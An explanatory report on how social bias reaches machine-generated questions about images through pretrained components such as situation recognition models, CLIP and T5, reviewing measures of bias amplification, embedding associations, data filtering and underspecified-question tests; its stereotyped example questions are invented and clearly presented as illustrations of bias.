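# Social bias in questions generated from images: how pretrained components pass it on, and how it is measured and reduced

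## How machines generate questions from images, and what makes a question biased

Visual question generation means producing a natural question about one or more images. It grew out of image captioning, and most systems reuse models that other people trained for other tasks, with one component processing the image and another writing the text. Those components learned from photographs and sentences that people made, so they may have also learned stereotypes that can reappear in the questions. Bias is harder to define in a question than in a caption because a question doesn't assert anything.

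### From captions to questions

*Neural Self Talk* (2015) adapted a captioning method so that a network, given only an image, produced questions about it. A few months later, Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues (2016) named the task in *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* and limited it to questions that might start a conversation, excluding any that a person can answer just by looking. For a picture of horses, they would accept "Who won the race?" but not "How many horses are in the field?" Another of their examples is a photograph of the aftermath of a motorcycle crash. A captioning system of the time described it as a man standing next to a motorcycle, but the natural questions about it are whether anyone was injured and what caused the accident.

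That rule matters for bias because a system that follows it has to go beyond what the picture shows, and there it relies mostly on what its components learned earlier.

Crowd workers wrote 75,000 questions about 15,000 images for the project, and the team tried three kinds of generator. One predicted likely words from the image and assembled them into a sentence. Another used a translation approach, with a caption as the source text and a question as the target. The best results came from a recurrent network that took 4,096 numbers summarizing the image and produced the question word by word. Both of today's main designs therefore existed in 2016: the two-stage system, which turns the image into text and then the text into a question, and the end-to-end system, a single model that produces the question directly from the image. *Automatic Generation of Grounded Visual Questions* (2016) already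 combined them in a generator that used both captions of image regions and image features.

Early systems often produced generic questions such as "What is the person doing?", which suits any picture with a person in it (Mi, Montariol and colleagues, 2024, *ConVQG*). Later systems also took a hint, such as an expected answer or a fact about an object in the image. Mi and colleagues built theirs on BLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text together. During training, they also ran a small two-stage system that captioned the image and turned the caption into a question. They trained the main model to produce questions closer to the human-written question than to the two-stage system's question. They discarded the two-stage system after training.

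The simplest approach now is to prompt one large vision-language model. In such a model, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a small module converts those numbers into a form that a large language model can use. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) lists CLIP and LLaMA among the typical parts, so even a single model usually contains components that were first trained separately. The user has to supply very little. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), for example, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an image and an instruction to write an extremely challenging question about it.

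In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own questions. The model proposes questions about unlabeled images, and its original version rewrites them into harder ones and filters out the failures. The remaining questions become training data for the next round. After two rounds, the average question score rose by about 82 percent. The score combines how hard the relevant evidence is to find, how much of the image it covers, how much contextual reasoning and how much spatial reasoning the question needs, and how varied the questions are. It doesn't measure how the questions treat the people in the picture. A stereotyped question that was difficult and well grounded could pass the filter and be used to train the next version of the model.

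Mostafazadeh and colleagues intended their questions for conversation, on social media or with an automated assistant. *Enhancing the Learning Experience* (Stamatakis, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used models to write questions for educational videos from Khan Academy and TED-Ed. Without further training, one model often turned the prompt itself into a question ("What is the content of the video?"). For another model, fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task, raised the share of outputs that were questions from 88 to 99 percent. Other projects generate questions that people may never read, some of which become training data for models that answer questions. In *BodyCam-VQA* (2026), a vision-language model answers generated questions about body-worn camera footage, and a language model merges the answers into a fuller caption. The choice of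 questions affects which people and objects that caption mentions.

### Multi-VQG and its two designs

In *Multi-VQG*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2022) built both designs for the same task, which makes their work a convenient running example. Their systems see five photographs from one event, such as a wedding, and produce one question that people would want to answer. The intended uses were social media bots, companion robots, assistants and reminiscence therapy. The accompanying MVQG dataset contains 31,421 questions that crowd workers wrote for 9,699 photo sequences.

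These systems use several pretrained models. T5 is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one text as input and generates another. VL-T5 extends T5 to accept image features alongside text, and treats every task, such as captioning or question answering, as text generation. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map a picture and a matching sentence to nearby points in a shared vector space. Yeh and colleagues use the image encoder. Grounded situation recognition identifies the activity in an image, the people and things that fill its roles, and where they appear.

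In the end-to-end system, an image network turns the whole photograph and each object region into lists of numbers, and the system adds each region's position and the photograph's place in the sequence. A situation recognition model also predicts one verb and between one and six role nouns for each photograph. For a picture of a man teaching a boy, it gives "teaching" as the verb, "man" as the agent and "room" as the place. These words leave out the boy, though the image numbers may still represent him. VL-T5 then writes the question from the words and the image numbers, after the situation recognition model has already chosen a gendered noun for the person.

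In the two-stage system, VL-T5 first generates a description of the photographs, and T5 turns the description into a question. Yeh and colleagues tried plain captions, stories and summaries as the description.

| Component | Training that Yeh and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Situation recognition model | Pretrained, on data they do not name |
| VL-T5, end-to-end | First one of three sets (commonsense questions about scenes, photo stories, or the 2016 questions of Mostafazadeh and colleagues), then MVQG |
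| VL-T5 as the captioner | Commonsense questions about scenes, then captions, stories or summaries |
| T5 as the question writer | SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about text passages, then descriptions paired with MVQG questions |
| CLIP's image half, in some versions | Pretrained, on data they do not name, then tuned with the rest |

The paper also does not give the original training data of T5 and VL-T5, so a reader could not trace a stereotype in a question to its source from the paper alone.

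In the two-stage system, the captioner receives the verb and role nouns from situation recognition as well as the image. In the versions with CLIP, a VL-T5 model replaces T5 in the second stage and takes both the image and the description as input. Only the plain version generates questions from text alone, so if its captioner describes a woman as a nurse, the second stage cannot check that against the image.

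Neither design was clearly better. Yeh and colleagues had crowd workers rank questions for 100 photo sequences. When asked which question they would want to answer, the workers ranked the questions from the story-based two-stage system first 33.97 percent of the time, those from an end-to-end system with CLIP and no story training 33.89 percent, and those from an end-to-end system with story training 32.13 percent. Yeh and colleagues interpret their overall results as favoring story information, but the differences on this criterion are very small.

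The paper's ethics statement warns that someone could use a similar method to generate sexist or racist questions on purpose. It also warns that the questions "might inherit the biases of their training data", because the systems contain a pretrained situation recognition model and T5. The same reasoning applies to CLIP and VL-T5, which the warning does not mention. The paper calls for more research but does not measure the problem. Its human evaluation used criteria such as naturalness, relevance to the event and engagement, and its automatic scores compared the output with human-written questions.

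Researchers still build two-stage systems. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) describes an eight-step pipeline that captions crops of an image, combines the captions with any writing visible in the image, and prompts a model to generate questions from that text. The output serves as training data. *Questions beyond Pixels* (2026), which deals with aerial and satellite images, uses a model that generates a caption and then a question, but the question generator receives the captioner's internal features rather than the finished caption. In *Improved interactivity and automated response for visual question answering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a T5 model to turn captions into questions for training an answering model. The captions came with a photo dataset, so they built only the second stage.

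### What makes a question biased

Social bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the input, in how a model treats or depicts social groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as unequal treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from long-standing inequalities of power. The first definition is easier to test, because a researcher can keep the picture the same and vary the group, but the second helps identify which differences matter. For example, a system that asked people in their thirties about holidays slightly more often than people in their forties would be biased by the first definition, though few people would mind.

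A related idea is representational harm, which Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, define as harm that occurs when a system portrays some groups less favorably than others and so affects what people believe about them. They distinguish five types: stereotyping groups, demeaning them, erasing them, treating the link between looks and group membership as natural, and imposing identity labels on people without their say. They measure captions, but one of their reasons for expecting harm also applies to questions. A caption mentions only what is most salient in a picture, and a question usually has room for even less. The choice of what is salient is subjective and can differ by group.

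*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives good grounds for thinking that a question can do this kind of harm even though it makes no claim. Speech act theory distinguishes the words of an utterance, what the speaker does with them, and their effects in the world. "Can you pass the salt?", for example, is a question used to make a request. Corvi and colleagues treat representational harm as an effect, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which an utterance can have whatever its grammatical form. Their catalogue of harmful utterances includes questions. They classify "Why are [social group] always whining?" as dehumanization, because it likens adults to children, and "Aren't [social group 1] and [social group 2] basically the same?" as erasure.

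Their framework covers text without images and classifies utterances one at a time. A question generated from a photograph may look harmless until someone compares it with the questions generated from photographs of other people. A question can be biased through what it presupposes, what topic it picks, what it calls the person, or what it invites the reader to speculate about. The four examples below are invented.

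A question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a direct answer. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in scrubs at a bedside, and the system produces "Which doctor does she assist?" Anyone who answers directly accepts that she is not the doctor. If the system produces "What does he specialize in?" for a man in the same scrubs, it has sorted the two by gender without stating anything about either. People make the same kind of assumption when they write captions. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch and German crowd workers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. A system that generates questions from such a caption will tend to presuppose that she is.

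Bias in the choice of topic is harder to catch, because each question may be polite on its own. Given photos of two chefs, each posing with an award, a system might ask the man "How did you come up with the winning dish?" and the woman "How does your family cope with the late hours?" Either question would be fine if both chefs were equally likely to be asked it.

There is good evidence that human questioners show this pattern. Fu, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2016), in *Tie-breaker*, studied 81,906 turns by journalists at press conferences after tennis matches. They trained a simple language model on live match commentary and used it to compute each question's perplexity, which for a question of *N* words is the *N*th root of the inverse of the probability the model gives to the whole question. The higher the perplexity, the less the wording resembles match commentary. Questions to women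 had higher perplexity on average than questions to men. The difference held when Fu and colleagues averaged by player, so a few frequently interviewed stars do not explain it, and it was larger among unusual questions. The transcripts do not identify the journalists, and different reporters may cover the men's and women's games, so the result does not show that any one reporter treats the sexes differently. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) found that interviewers were almost three times as likely to ask women about gender empowerment as to ask men.

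A generated question can also be biased in how it refers to a person. A system might produce "What is the girl typing?" for a forty-year-old woman and "What is the engineer typing?" for the man at the next desk. A singular pronoun such as "he" or "she" also commits the question to a gender, as in "What is he speaking about?", a machine-generated question from *Customized Image Narrative Generation via Interactive Visual Question Generation and Answering* (2018). This is the imposed identity label that Wang and colleagues describe. *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (2018) found that an answering model had learned different rules for "What is he doing?" and "What is she doing?" If another model answers the generated question, a wrong guess at gender could therefore change the answer.

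The last kind of bias is speculation that the image cannot confirm or rule out. Suppose a system is shown a man beside an expensive car, and it asks "Is that his car?" if he has dark skin but "Where is he driving to?" if he has light skin. Nothing in the photograph answers the first question, so anyone who tries to answer it must rely on expectations, and the question itself expresses a suspicion. Banning unanswerable questions would not be a sensible remedy, because Mostafazadeh and colleagues define the task as generating such questions. A fair system should instead avoid making unflattering guesses about one group more often than another.

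### The missing audit

Searches of arXiv and the web up to December 2026 found no study that audits machine-generated questions about images for social bias, though they may have missed one. The closest studies each measure something else.

*Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2022) is the closest to this report's subject, but it audits questions written by people. It sorted them by words such as "woman" and "he" and found about twice as many questions about men as about women in every dataset it examined. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) evaluates vision-language models' answers about news photographs. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does generate questions, but uses them to expose bias in another model's answers. Part of its scoring scheme rates how directly a question requests a biased answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating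 assesses the question as a test, not the fairness of the system that generated it.

*BQA* (2024) used Gemini to write questions about videos of people's body language. These questions were suitable for studying bias in question generation, but the paper did not compare those written about men with those written about women. It checked that most questions began with a question word and measured how much their wording repeated itself. The repetition scores were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85 for the training, validation and test sets. The paper cites this balance as confirming "the fairness of the question distribution", by which it means that the three sets are equally varied. It also reports finding no gender bias, but that test counted the mistakes models made when answering questions about men and about women.

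## Bias in the models that read the image

A model that labels photographs can often raise its accuracy by relying on what usually appears together. For example, it can label a spatula that it barely detects because people often cook with spatulas. Likewise, if most of the cooks in the training photographs are women, a model with no clear visual evidence of a cook's gender will be right more often if it always answers "woman". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that a model trained on such photographs can produce labels that are more lopsided than the ones it learned from. They measured labels, not captions or questions, but the question generator in Multi-VQG receives similar labels as part of its input.

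### From imSitu to Multi-VQG

Zhao and colleagues worked with imSitu, a set of about 125,000 photographs that annotators had labeled with verbs and role nouns. The recognition model that Yeh and colleagues used in Multi-VQG, the Joint Situation Localizer (JSL), predicts the same kind of labels. Pratt, Yatskar and colleagues (2020) built JSL in *Grounded Situation Recognition* and trained it on SWiG. To make SWiG, they kept imSitu's images, role labels and division into training and test sets, and added 278,336 boxes showing where the people and things are. Any imbalance between men and women in imSitu's labels is therefore in SWiG too.

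The 2017 amplification figures apply less directly to JSL, because Zhao and colleagues tested a conditional random field. That model scores each combination of an activity and the nouns in its roles, then picks the highest-scoring one. JSL picks the verb first and then fills the roles one at a time, using the verb and the nouns already chosen. Both models can use the activity as a clue to the person's gender, but Pratt and colleagues did not measure how much JSL does so.

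The data and the model remained in use. *Location-Aware Visual Question Generation with Lightweight Models* (2023) includes, for comparison, a VL-T5 question generator that uses the output of the same recognition model. The recognition experiments in *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (2025) use the SWiG dataset.

### How the 2017 model exaggerated its data

Zhao and colleagues first counted how often each activity occurred with a man or a woman as its agent. For an activity *o* and a group *g*, they defined the bias score as

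$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of images that show the activity with that group, and the sum below the line covers all the groups. With two groups, a score of 0.5 means an even split.

In the training images for cooking, 66 percent of the agents were women, so the score for women was 0.66. Among the new images that the trained model labeled as cooking, 84 percent had a woman as the agent. This increase of 0.18 in the link between women and cooking is an example of bias amplification.

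The 33 and 68 percent in the paper's abstract are the gaps between the shares of women and men: 66 minus 33 in the training data, and 84 minus 16 in the predictions. Readers can easily mistake them for the share of women. The abstract also says that cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women, which makes the imbalance sound smaller than it was, because the training data showed twice as many women as men cooking.

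A modest amount of guessing could have this effect. Suppose that the cook's gender is obvious in half the photographs, and that the model answers "woman" for all the others. It would recognize women in 33 percent of the photographs and guess "woman" in another 50 percent, for a total of 83 percent. This is only an illustration, because Zhao and colleagues did not count the ambiguous photographs. Their model did have to guess a lot, though, since it got both the verb and a role's noun right only about 24 percent of the time.

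To summarize all the activities in one number, they used the mean amplification:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^{*}(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^{*}(o,g)\right]$$

Here *b** is the score in the training data, *b̃* is the score in the model's predictions, |*O*| is the number of activities and |*G*| is the number of groups. The condition under the second sum selects the group that was already overrepresented in each activity. Cooking therefore adds 0.18 to the sum for women and nothing for men. If the model had reduced the imbalance, cooking would have added a negative number.

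Zhao and colleagues dropped activities that people don't usually perform, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. Men were the more common agents for 64.6 percent of the verbs. The mean amplification was 0.050, so the majority group's share grew by five percentage points on average. It was larger, 0.072, for verbs where one gender already had more than 70 percent of the agents. Some individual verbs changed far more than the average:

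| Activity | Men among the agents in training | Men among the agents in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| Tuning | 87.8% | 100% |

Only 45.75 percent of the verbs showed any amplification, however, so the average comes from a minority of verbs with fairly large increases.

The team found a similar pattern in COCO, a set of photographs labeled with everyday objects. COCO's object labels don't distinguish men from women, so the team searched the human-written captions for the words "man" and "woman" and removed images whose captions mentioned both. Of the 66 objects they kept, 86.6 percent appeared more often with men. The mean amplification was 0.036. For keyboards and computer mice, which already appeared more often with men, the share of men rose by more than ten percentage points.

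The gender labels limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Zhao and colleagues used two categories, as perceived by the people who annotated the images, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An annotator who saw only a cook's back may have relied on the kitchen to choose a label, so some of the imbalance in the training labels may reflect annotators' assumptions. The measure also uses the training data as its baseline, so a model that exactly reproduced the two-to-one ratio for cooking would score zero. A model perfectly corrected by the method Zhao and colleagues proposed would also score zero, because the method pulls predictions back toward the training ratios.

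### Tests on newer recognition models

The 2017 measure covers one activity at a time, and *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) showed that it can miss bias in combinations of labels. In imSitu, most people unloading something are men, and so are most people indoors, but most people unloading something indoors are women. The men tend to be unloading packages outside, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes. A model can learn the link between a combination and gender even if a researcher has balanced each label separately.

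To test this, the three researchers repeated images from imSitu until men and women were about equally common for every verb and for both indoor and outdoor scenes. They then trained a ResNet-50 network on the balanced set. The mean amplification was only 0.003 by the 2017 measure, but that measure adds increases and decreases together, so they can cancel out. When the researchers included combinations of labels and ignored the sign of each change, the figure was 0.094. For combinations alone, it was 0.180.

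These larger numbers call for some caution because, once the signs are removed, random fluctuations in either direction count as amplification, and the shares for rare combinations fluctuate a lot. Still, the unloading example shows that balancing labels one by one does not remove every gender cue.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tested nine networks on parts of imSitu. Several were vision transformers, a newer design than the network behind the 2017 results. By the 2017 measure, eight of the nine changed the imbalance by less than 0.003 in either direction. The exception was SqueezeNet, a very small network, at 0.256. These results do not show that newer networks have solved the problem, because the tests used only activities in which neither gender outnumbered the other by three to one or more. That excludes many of the verbs where the 2017 team found the most amplification. In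 a second, exactly balanced set, the 2017 measure was necessarily zero for every network, because it adds up only groups with a score above one half and a balanced set has none.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that a modern network uses the surroundings to predict a person's gender. They trained a vision transformer on COCO photographs in which 12 kinds of object appeared equally often with men and with women. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to the gender prediction, and even with the person fully visible, about 46 percent came from pixels outside the person. In one example, as they covered more of the person, the network relied increasingly on skis and ski poles, which were not among the balanced objects. They proposed a new measure that can detect this and also separate the effect of gender on activity labels from the reverse.

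None of these experiments used JSL or another system that fills in a noun for each role. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), six large vision-language models captioned photographs from two datasets. Three of them, including Qwen3VL, favored opposite genders on the two datasets. Only Idefics3 consistently favored the same gender. A model that looks fair on one set of photographs may therefore not be fair on another.

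### Measuring associations in vision encoders

A vision encoder such as CLIP's image half produces a list of numbers instead of words, so researchers have no labels to count. They usually check which lists, or vectors, are similar. Cosine similarity measures similarity by the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An embedding association test compares four sets of vectors. The standard example uses pictures of flowers (*X*), pictures of insects (*Y*), pleasant pictures (*A*) and unpleasant pictures (*B*). For each flower or insect *w*, the tester calculates how much closer it is to the pleasant pictures than to the unpleasant ones:

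$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is then the difference between the average flower and the average insect, divided by the standard deviation across all of them:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose *s* averages 0.08 for flowers and 0.02 for insects, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then *d* is 1.5, so the encoder places flowers much closer to pleasant things than insects are. To test for social bias, researchers replace the flowers and insects with pictures of, say, white and Black Americans. Words can replace pictures in any of the four sets, because CLIP's text encoder maps words into the same space as pictures.

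Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on each of 131 CLIP models. The models had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Some tests covered race, gender and age, while others compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. In 79 percent of the 3,406 results, the association ran in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. The effects were large for the nonhuman tests, with *d* above 1, and weaker and more variable for social groups.

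The tests that use only pictures are the most relevant to Multi-VQG, because some of its versions use CLIP's image half without its text half. On average, the models placed white Americans closer than Black Americans to pleasant pictures, women closer than men, and older people closer than younger people. The tests that used only words gave the opposite result for age, so a person's age can carry a different association depending on which half of CLIP a system uses.

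Testing for pleasantness doesn't show whether an encoder places a woman in scrubs closer to "nurse" than to "doctor", which would matter more for many questions. Researchers also disagree about whether CLIP's associations affect systems built on it, as the studies reviewed in *From Global to Local* (2025) show.

### What predicts bias in a CLIP model

Ghate and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the effect size depended on a model's training data, design and size. Only the choice of training data was a significant predictor; the number of parameters and the number of training pairs were not. They compared each family of datasets with CC12M, a set of 12 million image-caption pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on LAION data had effect sizes about 0.33 higher, and OpenAI's original models about 0.35 higher. The largest difference,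 0.61, was for models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering aimed at better performance tends to increase bias. Their regression is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it pools all 26 tests, eight of which compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons. A model that links flowers with pleasant things more clearly gets a higher effect size, although this link is not a social bias. These nonhuman associations were also stronger in models that did better on a set of 35 image tasks, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. Some of the apparent effect of filtering may therefore come from stronger nonhuman associations in better models.

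The results for social groups were mixed. In the tests that used only pictures, models that performed better tended to have a stronger racial association (correlation of 0.35). In the gender tests that paired pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, models that performed better tended to have an association more favorable to men (−0.51).

The finding that size makes no difference is also open to doubt. CC12M is one of the smallest datasets in the study, and models trained on YFCC15M, another small dataset, were not clearly more biased than CC12M's, so it is hard to separate the effect of a dataset's size from that of its contents. Ghate and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of nine models linked larger training sets with less bias, whereas *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models can amplify gender and racial bias when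 their training data is imbalanced.

There is more direct evidence that the contents of the data matter. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a dataset that others had used to train CLIP models. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured the share of women in the images whose captions contained the word. They then compared this share with how much closer a CLIP model placed the word to photographs of women than to photographs of men.

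The first predicted the second well. A straight line accounted for between 57 and 71 percent of the variation among words, depending on the test photographs, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. This is a correlation, since Girrbach and colleagues did not change the data and retrain a model, but it would be surprising if so close a match arose some other way. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

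In images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, men appeared 57 percent more often than their share of the dataset would predict. People whom the classifier labeled Black appeared 51 percent more often, those it labeled Middle Eastern 206 percent more often, and those it labeled White 22 percent less often. The racial labels are uncertain, however, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately.

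### How filtering changes who is in the data

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs that it has not released, so outsiders can't repeat this kind of analysis on those pairs. But they can study what happens when developers use CLIP to choose training data for other models. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) did this for DataComp, a project that collected image-text pairs from the web.

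The filter calculates the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the accompanying text, and keeps the pair if the similarity is above a threshold. In DataComp, the threshold keeps the top 30 percent of pairs. The aim is to discard images with useless descriptions, but the score depends on what CLIP learned to match. If CLIP is worse at matching pictures and descriptions of some group, the filter will remove more of that group's data.

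Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after. The people in the pictures had not reported their gender or age, so Hong and colleagues estimated both with a commercial face-analysis system. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, there were 42.1 percent more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterward. The filter had removed a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented, which the researchers call "exclusion amplification". Estimating gender from CLIP's own vectors instead gave a smaller difference in the same direction, with the filter keeping 28 percent of the images of men and 25 percent of those of women.

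Among older people, the filter kept fewer images of women than of men, but among children and teenagers it kept fewer images of boys than of girls. Texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" were less likely to pass than texts with other identity words. The filter kept 48 percent of the pairs with English text, compared with 30 percent of all pairs, which is unsurprising given that CLIP learned from English captions.

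The filter removed images of people labeled Asian at the highest rate, followed by those labeled white, Latino and Black. These rates don't show a simple preference for the majority group. White people still made up most of the faces after filtering because they had made up two-thirds of them before.

Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, so their audit can't show how these removals affect an encoder's associations. They also could not establish why a particular group's images failed more often. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor image descriptions, in which case even a filter with no social bias of its own would remove more of their pictures.

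## Bias in the models that write the text

A neutral description can still lead to a stereotyped question, because a question often needs words that the description doesn't supply. Suppose the first stage of a two-stage system describes a photograph as "a doctor talking to a patient". The second stage may need a pronoun to ask what the doctor is saying, and the description doesn't indicate whether to use "he" or "she". The model will tend to choose the pronoun that was more common in similar training text.

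### How likely words become a stereotyped question

T5 and similar models write a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole question *q* with *N* tokens, given a description *d*, is

$$P(q\mid d)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(q_t\mid d,\,q_1,\dots,q_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. If doctors are usually "he" in that text, the model will probably learn to use "he" for doctors too.

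The way a system picks words can then make the imbalance worse. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" a probability of 0.3 after "What is", a system that samples words according to their probabilities will write "he" twice as often as "she", but one that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time. The pronoun also affects the rest of the question, because the probability of each later word depends on the words before it.

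Fine-tuning on questions changes these probabilities, though the human-written questions used for it can be stereotyped too.

### The text that T5 learned from

T5's developers pretrained it on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which contains about 156 billion tokens from 365 million web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what C4 contains and what its filters removed. C4's creators started from a copy of the web made in April 2019. They dropped very short pages, lines without closing punctuation, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99 percent probability of being English. They also dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

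That last filter removed much more than pornography. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the rejected pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law or religion. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more likely to appear on rejected pages than words for racial and ethnic groups. In a small sample the researchers read themselves, 22 percent of the rejected pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

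The filter also removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier labeled African American English and 32 percent of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those it labeled White-aligned English. These rates may exaggerate the difference. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it could have labeled some pages African American English partly because they contained words on the list.

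Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to work less well on text by and about the groups C4 leaves out, but they didn't train a model to test this. A model trained on few ordinary pages about gay couples could plausibly generate a question about a man's wife from a photo of him wearing a wedding ring.

### Questions that the text does not settle

Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, developed UnQover, a method for testing whether a model links a group with an activity when the text gives it no reason to. The tester takes a template such as "[Person 1] lives in the same city with [Person 2]. Who [activity]?" and fills the slots with, for example, Gerald, Jennifer and "was a hunter". The first sentence doesn't mention hunting, so an unbiased model should give both names the same score.

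A single comparison isn't reliable, however, because models also react to the order of the names and sometimes ignore what the question asks. The tester therefore swaps the names, and also asks the opposite question. A RoBERTa model, a type of language model that the team had fine-tuned to answer questions, gave these scores:

| First name in the text | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
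| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The first row alone suggests that the model considers Jennifer the hunter. To correct for order, the tester averages each person's score over both orders. To correct for a general preference for one name, the tester subtracts the average score for the opposite question:

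$$B(x)=\tfrac12\left[S_{12}(x,a)+S_{21}(x,a)\right]-\tfrac12\left[S_{12}(x,\bar a)+S_{21}(x,\bar a)\right]$$

Here *S* is the score for person *x*, the subscripts give the order of the names, *a* is the activity and *ā* is its opposite. For Gerald, this gives 0.40 − 0.235, or about 0.16. For Jennifer, it gives 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15. The final score is half the difference between the two people:

$$C(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12\left[B(x_1)-B(x_2)\right]$$

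The result is about 0.16 in Gerald's favor, so the model links hunting with Gerald after all. The paper gives 0.31 for this example, but that figure omits the final halving in its own formula. The tester then averages over many names and templates so no single name decides the outcome.

Li and colleagues applied the method to five BERT and RoBERTa models, using 140 names and 70 occupations. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, all five models linked "nurse", "model" and "dancer" with women's names. Yeh and colleagues used the same reading-comprehension dataset to train their question generator. The correction for order was essential because, in the large RoBERTa model, swapping the order of the names changed a person's score by an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

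These models have to answer Gerald or Jennifer, but a model that writes questions could ask something else, such as how the two met. A more direct test of a question-writing model would give it the same sentence, again with the names in both orders, and compare the probabilities of "Is Gerald a hunter?" and "Is Jennifer a hunter?" Small differences would matter most in a system that samples words according to their probabilities, because they change how often each question appears. In a system that always picks the most likely word, they matter only when they change which word is most likely.

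### Bias measured in T5 models

The UnQover experiments didn't include T5, but Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 UnQover questions to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. Each question compared two of 15 ethnic groups. The researchers counted how often the model favored each group, either by choosing it for a positive question or by choosing the other group for a negative one. The rate was 67.1 percent for "Jewish", 56.5 percent for "White", 39.3 percent for "Black" and 37.0 percent for "Arab".

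Dodge and colleagues then looked in C4 for the source of the difference. Of the words with a clear positive or negative tone in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2 percent were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". This is weak evidence that the bias came from pretraining, because it covers only two groups and the gap shrank to 2 points or less with two other lists of positive and negative words. UnifiedQA could also have learned the bias from the eight datasets used to fine-tune it. Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link.

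Another early experiment suggests that larger T5 models are more stereotyped. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) had models fill in the blank in sentences such as "___ worked as a nurse". The larger the T5 model, the more strongly it favored the pronoun matching the occupation's majority gender. In a second task, fine-tuned models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. The share of errors that followed a gender stereotype rose from 9 percent in the smallest T5 model to 16 percent in the largest, while the share that went against one fell from 7 to 1 percent. The larger models made fewer errors overall, though, so they didn't necessarily make more stereotyped ones.

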